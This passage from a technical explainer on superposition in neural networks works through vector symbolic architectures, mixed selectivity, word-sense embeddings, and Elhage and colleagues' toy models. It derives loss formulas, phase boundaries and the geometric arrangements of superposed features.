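Adding the three products gives the record h = (−1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 3, −1, 1). To find the color, we multiply h by the color vector entry by entry. Each entry of the color vector squares to 1, so this leaves the vector for "red" plus noise from the other two pairs. The result is (−1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −3, −1, −1). Its inner products with the three fillers, divided by 8, are 0.5 for "red" (it would be 1 without noise), −0.75 for "square" and −0.5 for "small". "Red" scores highest, so clean-up returns it.

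With k pairs in m dimensions, the noise in a score is typically about √(k/m), like the interference between random feature directions. In 1,000 dimensions, this is about 0.05 for three pairs, 0.1 for ten and 0.3 for a hundred. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) showed that the signal-to-noise ratio, √(m/k), is the same for holographic reduced representations and several other schemes, because it does not depend on the distribution of the vectors' entries.

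Clean-up fails when a wrong filler happens to score higher than the right one, which is more likely when the list of known fillers is long. For a list of N fillers and a small error rate ε per retrieval, Frady and colleagues derived the approximation

m/k ≈ 4 ln((N − 1)/(2ε))

At a 1% error rate, each stored pair needs about 43 dimensions with 1,000 fillers and about 71 with a million. This fits Plate's conclusion, reported in *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020), that the list of fillers can grow exponentially with m while accuracy stays the same.

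Ten roles and 1,000 possible fillers make 10,000 role–filler pairs. If each pair is a feature, about 430 dimensions hold all 10,000, with ten active at a time. Vector symbolic architectures therefore use superposition by design, and their designers know every direction in advance.

*Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information* (2020) simulated bundling without binding and found that roughly 50, 100 and 200 items fit into 256, 512 and 1,024 dimensions, respectively. An item counted as stored if its similarity to the sum was above 2/√m, where m is the number of dimensions. This threshold is about twice the typical similarity of unrelated vectors. A more conservative criterion halved the number of items. *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2021) tested bound pairs and also found that capacity grew linearly with dimension for most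 schemes, when an error rate of up to 3% was allowed. Errors increased slowly up to that capacity, then rapidly.

Frady and colleagues also measured capacity as total information, which reaches about half a bit per dimension when the list of known vectors is large. At this maximum, so many items are stored that individual retrievals are often wrong. In another experiment, they trained a network's encoding and decoding vectors to recall sequences of random symbols, and it did no better than the theory predicts for random vectors. This result may not hold for real data, which has statistical structure that training might exploit.

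### Population codes and mixed selectivity

In neuroscience, a population code represents a quantity through the joint activity of many neurons. For example, a neuron in the motor cortex responds to a broad range of arm movements, but most strongly to those in its preferred direction. Averaging the neurons' preferred directions, weighted by how active each neuron is, gives an estimate of the movement's direction. This code uses many noisy neurons to represent one quantity, whereas superposition represents more features than there are neurons.

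Neurons with mixed selectivity respond to combinations of variables, such as which object an animal saw and which task it is performing. These neurons may look polysemantic, but mixing can be useful even when there are plenty of neurons. Suppose a readout has to fire when exactly one of two on/off variables, a and b, is on. If every neuron responds to a, b or a weighted sum of the two, no threshold on a weighted sum of their activities can do this. Adding a neuron that responds only when both are on gives the activity another dimension and makes the readout possible, because a + b − 2ab is 1 when exactly one variable is on and 0 otherwise.

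In *The Importance of Mixed Selectivity in Complex Cognitive Tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) studied recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of two objects. They estimated the dimension of the activity from how many ways a linear readout could divide the task conditions into two groups. The dimension was high when the animals responded correctly and collapsed when they made errors, although the activity on error trials still carried information about the objects. There were 24 conditions, so their average responses could span at most 24 dimensions, far fewer than the number of recorded neurons. The researchers asked whether nonlinear mixing creates enough dimensions for flexible readout, whereas work on superposition asks how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions.

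In *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, Orhan and Ma (2015) analyzed neurons whose response to several objects combines their responses to each one. They found that some common forms of this mixing make the individual objects much harder to recover, often more so than a large increase in neural noise does.

A simple example shows why. Suppose two neurons respond to stimuli x_1 and x_2 with

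A = 0.6 x_1 + 0.4 x_2 and B = 0.4 x_1 + 0.6 x_2

Then x_1 = 3A − 2B. If each neuron has independent noise with variance σ², the estimate of x_1 has noise variance (9 + 4)σ² = 13σ², thirteen times as much as from a neuron that responds to x_1 alone. If both neurons weighted the stimuli equally, no readout could separate the stimuli. Orhan and Ma argued that differences in mixing between neurons, together with a particular form of correlated noise, can reduce this added noise. In the example, noise that is identical in both neurons adds a variance of only σ² to the estimate, because 3 − 2 = 1. The added noise does not come from having more features than neurons, since there are two of each. The interference in superposition, by contrast, remains even when the neurons are noiseless.

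### Word senses and vision neurons

A word embedding gives a word such as "tie" a single vector, even though the word has several senses. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2018), Sanjeev Arora, Yuanzhi Li and colleagues argued that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for the separate senses. To test this, they replaced two unrelated words in a text with one artificial word and trained new embeddings. The artificial word's vector was close to a weighted sum of the two original vectors.

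They then used sparse coding to recover the senses of real words. From 300-dimensional embeddings, they learned a dictionary of about 2,000 directions and expressed each word as a combination of at most five. For "tie", some of these directions related to clothing and others to sports results. The dictionary had more than six directions per dimension, so this was already a search for superposed directions in trained vectors. However, the vector for "tie" contains all of the word's senses at once, whereas a layer's activations should contain only the features present in the current input. Later researchers applied the same approach to activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for example, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million directions on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet.

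Interpretability researchers came to the idea by studying individual neurons. In *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They also found a neuron in an earlier layer that seemed to detect only cars. The next layer spread that neuron's output over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets the network use fewer neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can still tell them apart.

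This gave reason to suspect superposition but did not demonstrate it. Without knowing the network's full set of features, nobody could check whether they outnumbered its neurons. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial data, for which they chose the number of features.

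## When does a trained network share dimensions between features?

In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, training led features to share dimensions when the features were sparse and the decoder contained a ReLU. How much a feature shared also depended on its importance. The models are small enough that we can calculate most of these effects by hand.

### The ReLU output model

Each input is a list of n feature values. A value is zero with probability S, and otherwise it is a random number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, independently of the other features. The network compresses the list into m dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

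h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(W^T h + b)

The decoder uses the transpose of W, so it reads each feature along the same direction the encoder wrote it. Elhage and colleagues tied the weights this way to avoid ambiguity about which direction belongs to which feature. The bias b adds a constant b_i to the reading of feature i. If feature i has no direction, its reading is just b_i, and the best value of b_i is the feature's average, p/2.

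The hidden layer has no activation function and therefore no privileged basis, so plots of these models usually show W^T W, which does not change when the hidden space is rotated.

Training minimizes the squared error weighted by importance:

L = the average over inputs of the sum over i of I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The importance I_i stands for how much a feature would help a real network with its task. For example, a floppy-ear detector matters a great deal to a network that distinguishes dog breeds. As a control, the researchers also trained a linear model, which is identical but has no ReLU.

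### Results as features become rarer

The main runs used n = 20 features, m = 5 dimensions and importances I_i = 0.7^i, so the last feature counts about a thousandth as much as the first. The length of W_i is close to 1 if the network represents feature i and close to 0 if it doesn't. The sum of (Ŵ_i · W_j)² over all other features j, where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1, measures how much the other features overlap with feature i. This sum is 0 if feature i has a dedicated dimension. If it is 1 or more, some group of other features can activate feature i's direction as strongly as feature i itself.

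The linear model gave one dimension to each of the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen at every sparsity level. With dense features (p = 1), the ReLU output model did the same. Its biases were zero for the five features it kept, and for each of the others the bias equaled that feature's average value.

As the features became sparser, the ReLU output model began to represent more than five features. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, in antipodal pairs, while the most important ones kept their dedicated dimensions. At high sparsity, every feature was in superposition, and some overlaps were positive, with negative biases appearing alongside them. A larger model with n = 80, m = 20 and I_i = 0.9^i behaved like a scaled-up copy of the smaller one.

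An even smaller demonstration, with five features in two dimensions, passed through three arrangements:

| Sparsity S | Arrangement after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | The two most important features have dedicated dimensions, and the other three are dropped |
| 0.8 | The four most important features form two antipodal pairs, and the fifth is dropped |
| 0.9 | All five features form a pentagon |

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reported in comments published with the paper that they had reproduced the basic results. Readers can also repeat the 20-feature run on a web page, *Toy Model of Superposition*, with activation probabilities from 1 down to 0.001.

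### Why the linear model does not share

Without the ReLU, each output is a weighted sum of the feature values plus a constant. The best bias cancels the average error, so only the features' variance matters. Every feature has the same variance, σ² = p/3 − p²/4, and the loss becomes

L = σ² × [ the sum over i of I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + the sum over i ≠ j of I_j (W_i · W_j)² ]

Elhage and colleagues adapted this formula from earlier work by Saxe and others on linear networks. They called the first sum "feature benefit", since it falls as the network represents more features, and the second "interference". Sparsity enters only through σ², which multiplies both sums, so it cannot change which W is best.

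With two equally important features in one dimension, dropping one makes the bracket equal 1. The antipodal pair W = [1, −1] reduces the first sum to 0 but has an interference of 2. Shortening both directions to length 1/√2 reduces the interference to 1/2 and raises the first sum to 1/2, so the total is also 1. Sharing can match dropping a feature but can't do better. If the second feature has importance 1/2, the shortened pair gives 0.75, while dropping that feature gives only 0.5.

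The same is true for any n and m. W^T W has rank at most m, and the bracket measures how badly it approximates the identity matrix, with row j weighted by I_j. The Eckart–Young theorem, a standard result on low-rank approximation, implies that the bracket is at least the sum of the n − m smallest importances. Giving dedicated dimensions to the m most important features reaches this lower bound, and if all importances differ, no other W^T W does. In the 20-feature run, the linear model must leave about 17% of the importance-weighted variance unexplained.

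When features are equally important, different arrangements can have the same loss, so chance determines which one the network learns. Linda, in *If you're training any type of toy model of superposition*, trained linear networks on inputs with one active feature and found that squared error produced no consistent arrangement of directions from run to run. According to the post's calculations, this happens because three features at the corners of a triangle have exactly the same loss as two features with their own dimensions and a third that is dropped.

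Replacing the square of the error with its fourth power did give a clear pattern. In the triangle, with one feature on, the linear readout can be off by 1/3 on each of the three outputs. Dropping one feature instead gives an error of 1 on the third of inputs where that feature is on. The total squared error averages 1/3 per input in both cases, but the total fourth-power error averages 1/27 for the triangle and 1/3 for dropping a feature. Sharing can therefore be worthwhile even with a linear decoder and no ReLU, if the loss penalizes one large error more than several small ones.

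### How the ReLU and the bias suppress interference

With the ReLU in place, Elhage and colleagues split the loss according to how many features are active:

L = S^n L_0 + p S^(n−1) L_1 + ... + p^n L_n

Here L_k collects the errors on inputs with exactly k active features. For 20 features at p = 0.1, about 61% of inputs have two or more active. At p = 0.01 this falls to 1.7%, while 16.5% have exactly one, so L_0 and L_1 cover nearly all inputs. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) starts from this limit and studies inputs that always have exactly one active feature.

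L_0 is the sum of I_i ReLU(b_i)², which only penalizes positive biases. L_1 has two parts, each averaged over values x between 0 and 1:

- **Feature benefit:** the sum over i of I_i (x − ReLU(‖W_i‖² x + b_i))²
- **Interference:** the sum over i ≠ j of I_j ReLU((W_i · W_j) x + b_j)²

Suppose that only feature i is active and the biases are zero. If W_i · W_j is negative, the reading of feature j is also negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, the correct value. This negative interference therefore adds nothing to the loss, though it would in the linear model. This explains why sharing begins with antipodal pairs, whose only overlap is negative.

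Positive overlaps cause errors, but a negative bias can remove them. If the overlap is 0.3, feature j receives a false reading of at most 0.3, and a bias of −0.3 pushes this to zero or below. The bias also lowers the reading of feature j when it is active. The network can partly make up for this by lengthening the directions, which strengthens the signal but also the overlaps.

The pentagon illustrates this trade-off. Its neighboring directions have positive overlaps of 0.309 times the squared length. The table gives the total squared error when one feature is active and all features are equally important, averaged over that feature's value x.

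| Squared length | Bias | Reading of the active feature | Reading of each neighbor | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | x | 0.309x | 0.064 |
| 1 | −0.309 | ReLU(x − 0.309) | 0 | 0.076 |
| 1.447 | −0.447 | ReLU(1.447x − 0.447) | 0 | 0.032 |

The bias alone slightly increases the error, because it removes more signal than interference. Combined with longer directions, it halves the error. The active feature is then read correctly at x = 1, too low at smaller values, and as zero below 0.309. Two antipodal pairs with the fifth feature dropped have an average error of 0.067, about the same as the pentagon without a bias, so the pentagon's advantage comes almost entirely from combining the bias with longer directions. This fits the trained models, where positive overlaps and negative biases appeared together.

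Inputs with several active features still cause errors, as in the example with three directions at 120 degrees, but sparse data contains few such inputs. The errors are even rarer if each feature overlaps with only a few others.

### The phase diagram for two features in one dimension

Many things change at once in the 20-feature runs, so Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and one dimension to isolate whether a model drops a feature, makes it share a dimension or gives it a dimension of its own. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the activation probability p of both. For each combination they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They plotted the results on a map, which they called a phase diagram after the maps physicists draw of ice, water and steam. The map had a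 separate region for each of the three outcomes for the second feature.

They then compared this map with a theoretical one, based on the losses of three candidate weight matrices: W = [1, 0], W = [0, 1] and W = [1, −1]. To derive the theoretical map's boundaries, let the second feature have importance I ≤ 1.

**Dropping the second feature.** The first feature is read exactly. The best guess for the second is its average, p/2, so the error is its variance:

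I (p/3 − p²/4)

**Sharing in an antipodal pair, with no bias.** The readings are ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). Both are exact unless both features are active. If x_1 = 0.8 and x_2 = 0.3, the readings are 0.5 and 0, so each is off by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two uniform random numbers averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the loss is

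p² (1 + I)/6

Setting the two losses equal and dividing by p gives I/3 − Ip/4 = p(1 + I)/6. Multiplying by 12 and collecting terms gives 4I = p(2 + 5I), so the losses cross at

p = 4I/(2 + 5I)

Below this value, sharing has the lower loss.

| Importance I of the second feature | Sharing is better when p is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

An unimportant feature has to be much rarer before sharing helps, because sharing also causes errors on the important feature. For small I, the limit on how often features can be active is about 2I. If the second feature is more important, the network may drop the first instead. The limit is then 4/(5 + 2I), which is again 0.16 at I = 10.

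For the two on/off features earlier, sharing a dimension was better than dropping one feature only when p was below 1/3. The limit is higher here because two active features no longer cancel completely. The larger one leaves a remainder, which gives some information about its value.

### Why the change is abrupt

The lowest loss among the candidates is the lower of the two curves. When the features are equally important, the curves cross at p = 4/7, where the loss is 16/147, or about 0.109. At that point, the sharing curve has a slope of 8/21 and the dropping curve has a slope of 1/21. The lowest loss is therefore continuous at the crossing, but its first derivative jumps, which physicists call a first-order phase change. The best weights also jump directly from [1, −1] to [1, 0].

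This argument depends on which candidate solutions are compared. As Shi and colleagues point out, the calculated diagram compares a few selected solutions and the trained one shows where training ended, so neither establishes the best possible weights. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact expected loss for every possible W in the case without a bias. He found that some of the best weights differed from all three candidates and in places changed smoothly with sparsity. This explains a blurry area in the trained diagram, near the point where the three regions meet.

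McGrath also found a solution missing from the list. When both features are common and important, the best weights can be close to W = [1/√2, 1/√2]. He called this the "confused feature" regime. With these weights, both outputs are the average of the two features, (x_1 + x_2)/2, so the separate values cannot be recovered. Like W = [1, 1] in the earlier on/off example, this solution does not count as superposition if both features have to be recoverable.

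*Exact Phase Transitions in TMS* (Gerraty, 2023) works out the equal-importance case in full. The confused solution is best when S is below about 0.418, and an antipodal pair is best above that. The crossing is at p ≈ 0.582, close to the 4/7 from the simpler comparison. The two values are close because the confused solution has a loss of p/3 − p²/4, exactly the loss from dropping a feature and guessing its average. It achieves this without a bias because the quantity it loses, x_1 − x_2, already averages zero. The values differ slightly because the antipodal pair's best directions are slightly longer than 1, which offsets some of the cancellation when both features are active.

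Gerraty's calculation also shows that both solutions are local minima at every sparsity below 1, meaning that any small change to the weights increases the loss. Gradient descent, the standard training method, lowers the loss in small steps, so a model that starts near the worse solution can stay there. A phase diagram made by training models therefore depends on their starting weights as well as on the losses of the two solutions.

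### Three features in two dimensions

With a second dimension, an important feature can have a dimension of its own without displacing another feature. Elhage and colleagues gave the first two features importance 1, varied the importance I of the third, and compared four kinds of solution. Each kind can be identified by a combination of features that W maps to zero. For example, if W maps (0, 1, 1) to zero, then W_2 + W_3 = 0, so features 2 and 3 form an antipodal pair. The losses follow from the previous calculation.

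| Solution | Mapped to zero | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the third feature | (0, 0, 1) | I (p/3 − p²/4) |
| Drop one of the other two | (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Pair the third with one of the others | (0, 1, 1) or (1, 0, 1) | p² (1 + I)/6 |
| Pair the first two | (1, 1, 0) | p²/3 |

When I is below 1, the third feature is either dropped or paired, and the boundary is the same as before. When I is above 1, the third feature has its own dimension at every p. The other two share a dimension when p is below 4/7, and one of them is dropped when p is above 4/7. The 20-feature runs had the same pattern at moderate sparsity, with important features keeping their own dimensions while less important ones shared.

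The comparison leaves out the solution in which all three features overlap with each other. The diagram from trained models still showed distinct regions, but the researchers called this picture preliminary because larger models have many more ways to share dimensions between features.

### How far the boundaries depend on the setup

The boundaries move when the training setup changes. Redwood Research found in a replication that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions. *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* repeats the two-feature experiment with weight decay, a common technique that adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The antipodal pair has two nonzero weights and a dedicated feature has one, so sharing is now worthwhile only if it reduces the original loss by at least λ more than dedicating the dimension to one feature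 does.

This penalty reverses the effect of sparsity for very rare features, because representing a feature that is almost never active reduces the loss only slightly. With equal importances and λ = 0.01, by the formulas above, sharing is best only when p is between about 0.03 and 0.54. Below that range, it is best to store neither feature. The trained models in the experiment followed the same trend, although their diagram was noisy and only roughly matched the calculated one. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) adjusts weight decay to control how much superposition a toy model develops.

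Size matters as well. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the ReLU output model with 10,000 equally important features, of which an average of 50 were active at a time. They counted the represented features with the ratio

r = (the sum of ‖W_i‖²)² / (the sum of ‖W_i‖⁴)

which equals the number of nonzero directions if these all have the same length. At small widths, the features split into two groups, one with substantial directions and one with almost none, even though the data treated every feature alike. The represented group was always larger than m, so these models used superposition and dropped features at the same time. As the width increased, r rose smoothly until every feature had a direction.

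The split arises because dropping a feature adds a fixed amount to the loss, whereas the loss from storing one depends on interference from other features. If k of the n features are active on average, this interference grows with k and shrinks as the layer's width m increases. Guo and colleagues compared the two losses and estimated that the network starts to represent all n features at a width of order k log(n/k), and their trained models matched this estimate. Compressed sensing needs a width of the same order to recover k active features from n, although here a single ReLU layer does the decoding and some error is allowed.

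On the wide side of the transition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m. On the narrow side, it depended only weakly on width and was roughly proportional to k, because most of the loss came from dropped features. The fraction of features represented changes continuously across the transition, unlike the jump in the two-feature model. A single feature can still switch abruptly from dropped to represented, but among 10,000 features one switch barely changes the total.

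When some features were more frequent than others, the network represented the frequent ones first and gave them more space. The network then needed a wider layer to represent every feature, because the rarest features were the last to be worth storing. The loss was still lower than with equal frequencies.

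## What geometric arrangements do superposed features form?

When all features are equally important, equally rare and independent, the ReLU output model arranges them in regular shapes such as antipodal pairs, triangles and pentagons. Differences between features stretch or break these shapes, and correlated features can form clusters and circles instead.

### Dimensions per feature

Elhage and colleagues trained models with n = 400 features and m = 30 dimensions. They gave every feature an importance of 1 and varied only the sparsity. Since represented features have directions of length about 1, the sum of all squared lengths, written ‖W‖_F², roughly counts them. Dividing the width by this count gives the average number of dimensions per feature:

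D* = m / ‖W‖_F²

The number of features represented per dimension depends little on the exact size of the model. As long as the number of input features, n, is much larger than the number of hidden dimensions, m, adding more input features has no effect, and doubling m doubles the number of features represented.

As features become rarer, D* falls unevenly, with plateaus at 1 and 1/2. On the second plateau, which spans a wide range of sparsity, the features form antipodal pairs, two to a dimension. The model packs them more tightly only when they become rarer still.

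### The dimensionality of one feature

An average can hide very different individual cases, so Elhage and colleagues also defined the dimensionality of a single feature:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / (the sum over all j of (Ŵ_i · W_j)²)

Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. The denominator measures how much all the features together use feature i's direction. D_i is 1 for a feature with a dedicated dimension and 0 for a dropped feature. Lengthening all the feature vectors by the same factor leaves D_i unchanged but lowers D*.

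For directions of length 1, the denominator is 1 plus the squared overlaps with the other features.

| Arrangement | Size | Overlaps of one feature with the others | Denominator | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 features in 1 dimension | −1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 in 2 | −1/2 (twice) | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 | −1/3 (three times) | 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 in 2 | 0.309 (twice), −0.809 (twice) | 5/2 | 2/5 |
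| Square antiprism | 8 in 3 | 1/3 (twice), −1/3, 0.138 (twice), −0.805 (twice) | 8/3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism consists of two parallel squares, one turned 45 degrees relative to the other. Its dimensionality depends slightly on the distance between the squares. The table uses the distance at which the eight directions form a tight frame. If all edges have the same length instead, D_i is about 0.366.

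In every row, D_i equals the number of dimensions, m, divided by the number of features, n. This holds for any tight frame of equal-length directions, because WW^T = (n/m)I makes every denominator equal to n/m.

When Elhage and colleagues plotted D_i for every feature at every sparsity level, the points clustered at these five fractions and at 0. They did not cluster at 1, even though D* has a plateau there. With dense, equally important features, the model gains nothing by keeping 30 particular features rather than 30 mixtures of all 400. Each feature then gets a small share of a dimension that depends on chance, averaging 30/400 = 0.075. A D* of 1 therefore does not mean that individual features have dedicated dimensions.

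The pair, the triangle and the tetrahedron are all simplices, which place k + 1 features in k dimensions. Each simplex loses exactly one combination of its features, the one in which they all change by the same amount, as with the three directions at 120 degrees. This is the best combination to lose when the features are sparse and equally important, because the features are rarely all active together.

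### Spreading points on a sphere

The Thomson problem asks how electric charges that repel each other will settle on the surface of a sphere. Elhage and colleagues noticed that their model solves a similar problem. Suppose that a fixed number of features have directions of length 1, the biases are zero, and only one feature is active at a time. The only part of the loss that still depends on the arrangement is the interference, which is proportional to

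the sum over all i ≠ j of ReLU(W_i · W_j)²

Each direction is a point on a sphere in m dimensions, and the energy is a sum over pairs of points. Unlike in electric repulsion, a pair contributes exactly zero energy when its directions are 90 degrees or more apart.

The best arrangement of eight points is a square antiprism, which is also the shape that eight charges settle into in the Thomson problem. A cube has the same dimensionality, 3/8, but higher energy. Each corner of a cube has three neighbors with an overlap of 1/3, which contribute 3 × 1/9 = 0.33 to the energy. The antiprism in the table contributes only 2 × 1/9 + 2 × 0.138² = 0.26 per feature.

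The energy may also explain why antipodal pairs last over a wide range of sparsity. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can avoid positive overlaps altogether, and only an arrangement of m antipodal pairs reaches that maximum. Triangles and tetrahedra also avoid positive overlaps, but they hold fewer features per dimension. Arrangements with more than two features per dimension, such as the pentagon and the antiprism, have positive interference, which the model has to suppress with negative biases.

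### Shapes built from smaller shapes

Five charges on a sphere settle into a triangular bipyramid, which has three points around the equator and one at each pole. If the features shared three dimensions equally, each would have D_i = 3/5. Elhage and colleagues instead found features at 2/3 and at 1/2. The triangle lies in a plane, the two poles form an antipodal pair on the axis perpendicular to it, and the two groups don't overlap at all. The dimensionalities still add up to the three available dimensions:

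3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3

A tegum product is a shape made by placing smaller shapes in mutually orthogonal subspaces. A pentagonal bipyramid combines a pentagon with an antipodal pair, so the pentagon's five features each have dimensionality 2/5 and the pair's two features each have 1/2, rather than all seven having 3/7. An octahedron combines three antipodal pairs, so each of its six features has dimensionality 1/2.

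Tegum products may explain why a model with 30 dimensions contains two- and three-dimensional shapes, since the whole arrangement can be a product of many small shapes. Features in different factors never interfere with each other, which limits how many errors can add up when several features are active.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied the same quantity as D_i under the name capacity. They proved that the capacities of all features add up to at most m, and that the total reaches m only if the features divide into blocks that occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces, with the directions in each block covering its subspace evenly. The capacities in a block then add up to its number of dimensions, as they do for the triangle and the pair in the bipyramid. Directions within a block can have different lengths, in which case a feature's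 capacity is proportional to its squared length. The theorem does not determine how large the blocks are, so one large block satisfies it as well as many small ones.

The blocks in W^T W are easy to see only when the features of each block are listed next to each other. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses WW^T, which does not depend on the order of the features. For the triangular bipyramid, the eigenvalues of WW^T are 3/2 in the triangle's plane and 2 along the pair's axis. These are the inverses of the features' dimensionalities, which are 2/3 in the triangle and 1/2 in the pair.

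### One feature rarer than the rest

To see what happens when some features are active more often than others, Elhage and colleagues trained models with five equally important features in two dimensions. Four features were active with probability 0.05, and the researchers varied the fifth's probability. When all five probabilities were equal, the features formed a regular pentagon. The other four directions moved away from the fifth when it was more common and towards it when it was rarer.

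This stretching is gradual until the fifth feature is active about 2.5 times less often than the others. At that point, the best arrangement changes abruptly to two antipodal pairs, and the model no longer represents the fifth feature.

The errors calculated earlier for the pentagon give nearly the same limit. With its bias and lengthened directions, a regular pentagon has an average error of 0.032 when one feature is active. The two pairs are exact for the four common features, but the dropped feature costs 1/3 whenever it is active. If the fifth feature is active q times as often as each of the others, the two losses are proportional to

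0.032 × (4 + q) for the pentagon, and q/3 for the two pairs

They are equal at q ≈ 0.42, when the fifth feature is about 2.4 times rarer. This estimate ignores inputs with several active features and the stretching, which makes the pentagon slightly better.

Training confirmed that the switch happens where the loss curves of the two arrangements cross. Gradient descent rarely moves from one arrangement to the other, so many runs ended in the arrangement with the higher loss. Elhage and colleagues therefore had to train each model several times and keep the result with the lowest loss. The discarded runs showed how each arrangement's loss continues beyond the crossing point.

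### Correlated and anticorrelated features

Real features rarely occur independently. An image with fur, for example, is likely to also contain ears and eyes. Elhage and colleagues imitated this with correlated sets, in which all the features are active on the same inputs but have independent values. They also used anticorrelated sets, in which at most one feature is active at a time. Most of the models they trained on these sets had two hidden dimensions so that they could plot the feature directions.

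When two correlated pairs of features were represented in two dimensions, each feature's direction was orthogonal to its partner's and opposite that of a feature from the other pair. Two opposite features cause errors only when both are active, and the total squared error on those inputs averages 1/3. Correlated partners are active together with probability p, while features from different pairs are active together with probability p², so at p = 0.05 the loss is one-twentieth of what it would be if partners were opposite each other.

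With two anticorrelated pairs in two dimensions, the features in each pair ended up opposite each other. These features are never active together, which avoids the error that usually occurs when both features in an antipodal pair are active.

When three correlated pairs share two dimensions, the six features cannot all be orthogonal to their partners and still avoid overlapping with the other features. The directions formed a hexagon with partners side by side, which six independent features would not do. Adjacent partners overlap positively. Because partners are only active together, this overlap never makes an absent feature look present, whereas a negative overlap would make them cancel.

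In the larger model with two correlated sets of ten features in ten dimensions (n = 20, m = 10), each set formed a nearly orthogonal basis of the whole space. Only features from different sets overlapped substantially. Inputs that activate only one set therefore cause almost no interference, even though the model stores two features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues called this a local almost-orthogonal basis. If real networks have such bases, standard methods that assume orthogonal features could work on a narrow range of inputs. They would not work on all inputs, which is necessary for showing that a model never behaves in a certain way.

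**Merging.** When there is too little room even for neighboring directions, two correlated features can collapse into one. The model then stores their principal component, the combination that varies most, and discards the other. For two features that are always active together, with independent values between 0 and 1, the variances are

- 7p/12 − p²/2 for the sum, (x_1 + x_2)/√2
- p/12 for the difference, (x_1 − x_2)/√2

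When two features are rare, their sum has seven times the variance of their difference. Keeping only the sum gives a loss of p/12, while keeping one feature and dropping the other gives a loss of about p/3, four times as much.

Elhage and colleagues followed this change with three correlated pairs at different activation probabilities.

| Activation probability p | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Up to about 0.05 | Six separate directions, with partners side by side |
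| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| Above 0.5 | The closest to principal component analysis |

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the m combinations of features with the most variance, as does the best linear model. Superposition works better as features become rarer, and PCA works better as they become more correlated. When features are both rare and correlated, the models mix the two strategies.

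These results bear on whether researchers could find polysemantic neurons by training a second network and checking which feature groupings changed. This test would work if networks grouped features at random. But if correlations in the data determine which features share dimensions, two networks trained on the same data may group them in the same way, and the test could miss those neurons.

### When interference helps

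The side-by-side arrangement suggests that interference between correlated features can do more than cause tolerable errors. Prieto and colleagues studied when it improves the reconstruction. In the extreme case, two features always have the same value x, and the layer has one dimension with W = [1/√2, 1/√2]. The reading of the first feature is

x/2 + x/2 = x

Half of the reading comes from the feature itself and half from interference by the other feature, so it is exact only because of the interference.

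The same can happen with many features. Suppose the variation of n features is confined to m independent patterns. The best linear model then reconstructs every feature exactly, once the bias has accounted for the averages. Feature i contributes ‖W_i‖² x_i to its own reading, so the interference must supply the rest:

interference on feature i = (1 − ‖W_i‖²) x_i

It is proportional to the correct value. Real data fit a few patterns only approximately, and the remainder still acts as noise. A ReLU and a negative bias can filter out some of this noise, so one model can use both mechanisms.

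Prieto and colleagues expected constructive interference when the layer is narrow compared with the number of features and training uses weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Reading each feature mainly from its own activity requires giving it a direction of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of represented features. If the network only has to project the data onto m shared patterns, the squared weights add up to m.

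The first experiment used 12 features, one for each month. For each sample, the researchers picked a point on a circle and made each month more likely to be active the closer it was to that point. With the paper's default settings, a month at the chosen point is active about 95% of the time, one a quarter turn away about 12%, and one on the opposite side less than 0.1%.

A linear model placed the months on the circle that these correlations imply. The ReLU output model did the same for widths m below six, but formed antipodal pairs from m = 6 to m = 10. Six dimensions are just enough for twelve features in antipodal pairs, and opposite months rarely occur together, so they can share a dimension almost without error. At m = 12, every month had its own dimension and the circle disappeared from the weights.

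### Clusters and circles from real text

Next, Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on text, in a setting they called Bag-of-Words Superposition. Each of the 10,000 features indicated whether a particular common word appeared in a passage of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. The features have realistic correlations, but they are known in advance, unlike a language model's features.

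At m = 200, words with related meanings had similar directions and formed clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker at m = 800 but returned when the researchers added weight decay, as the argument about weights predicts. Packing independent features as far apart as possible would not produce such clusters.

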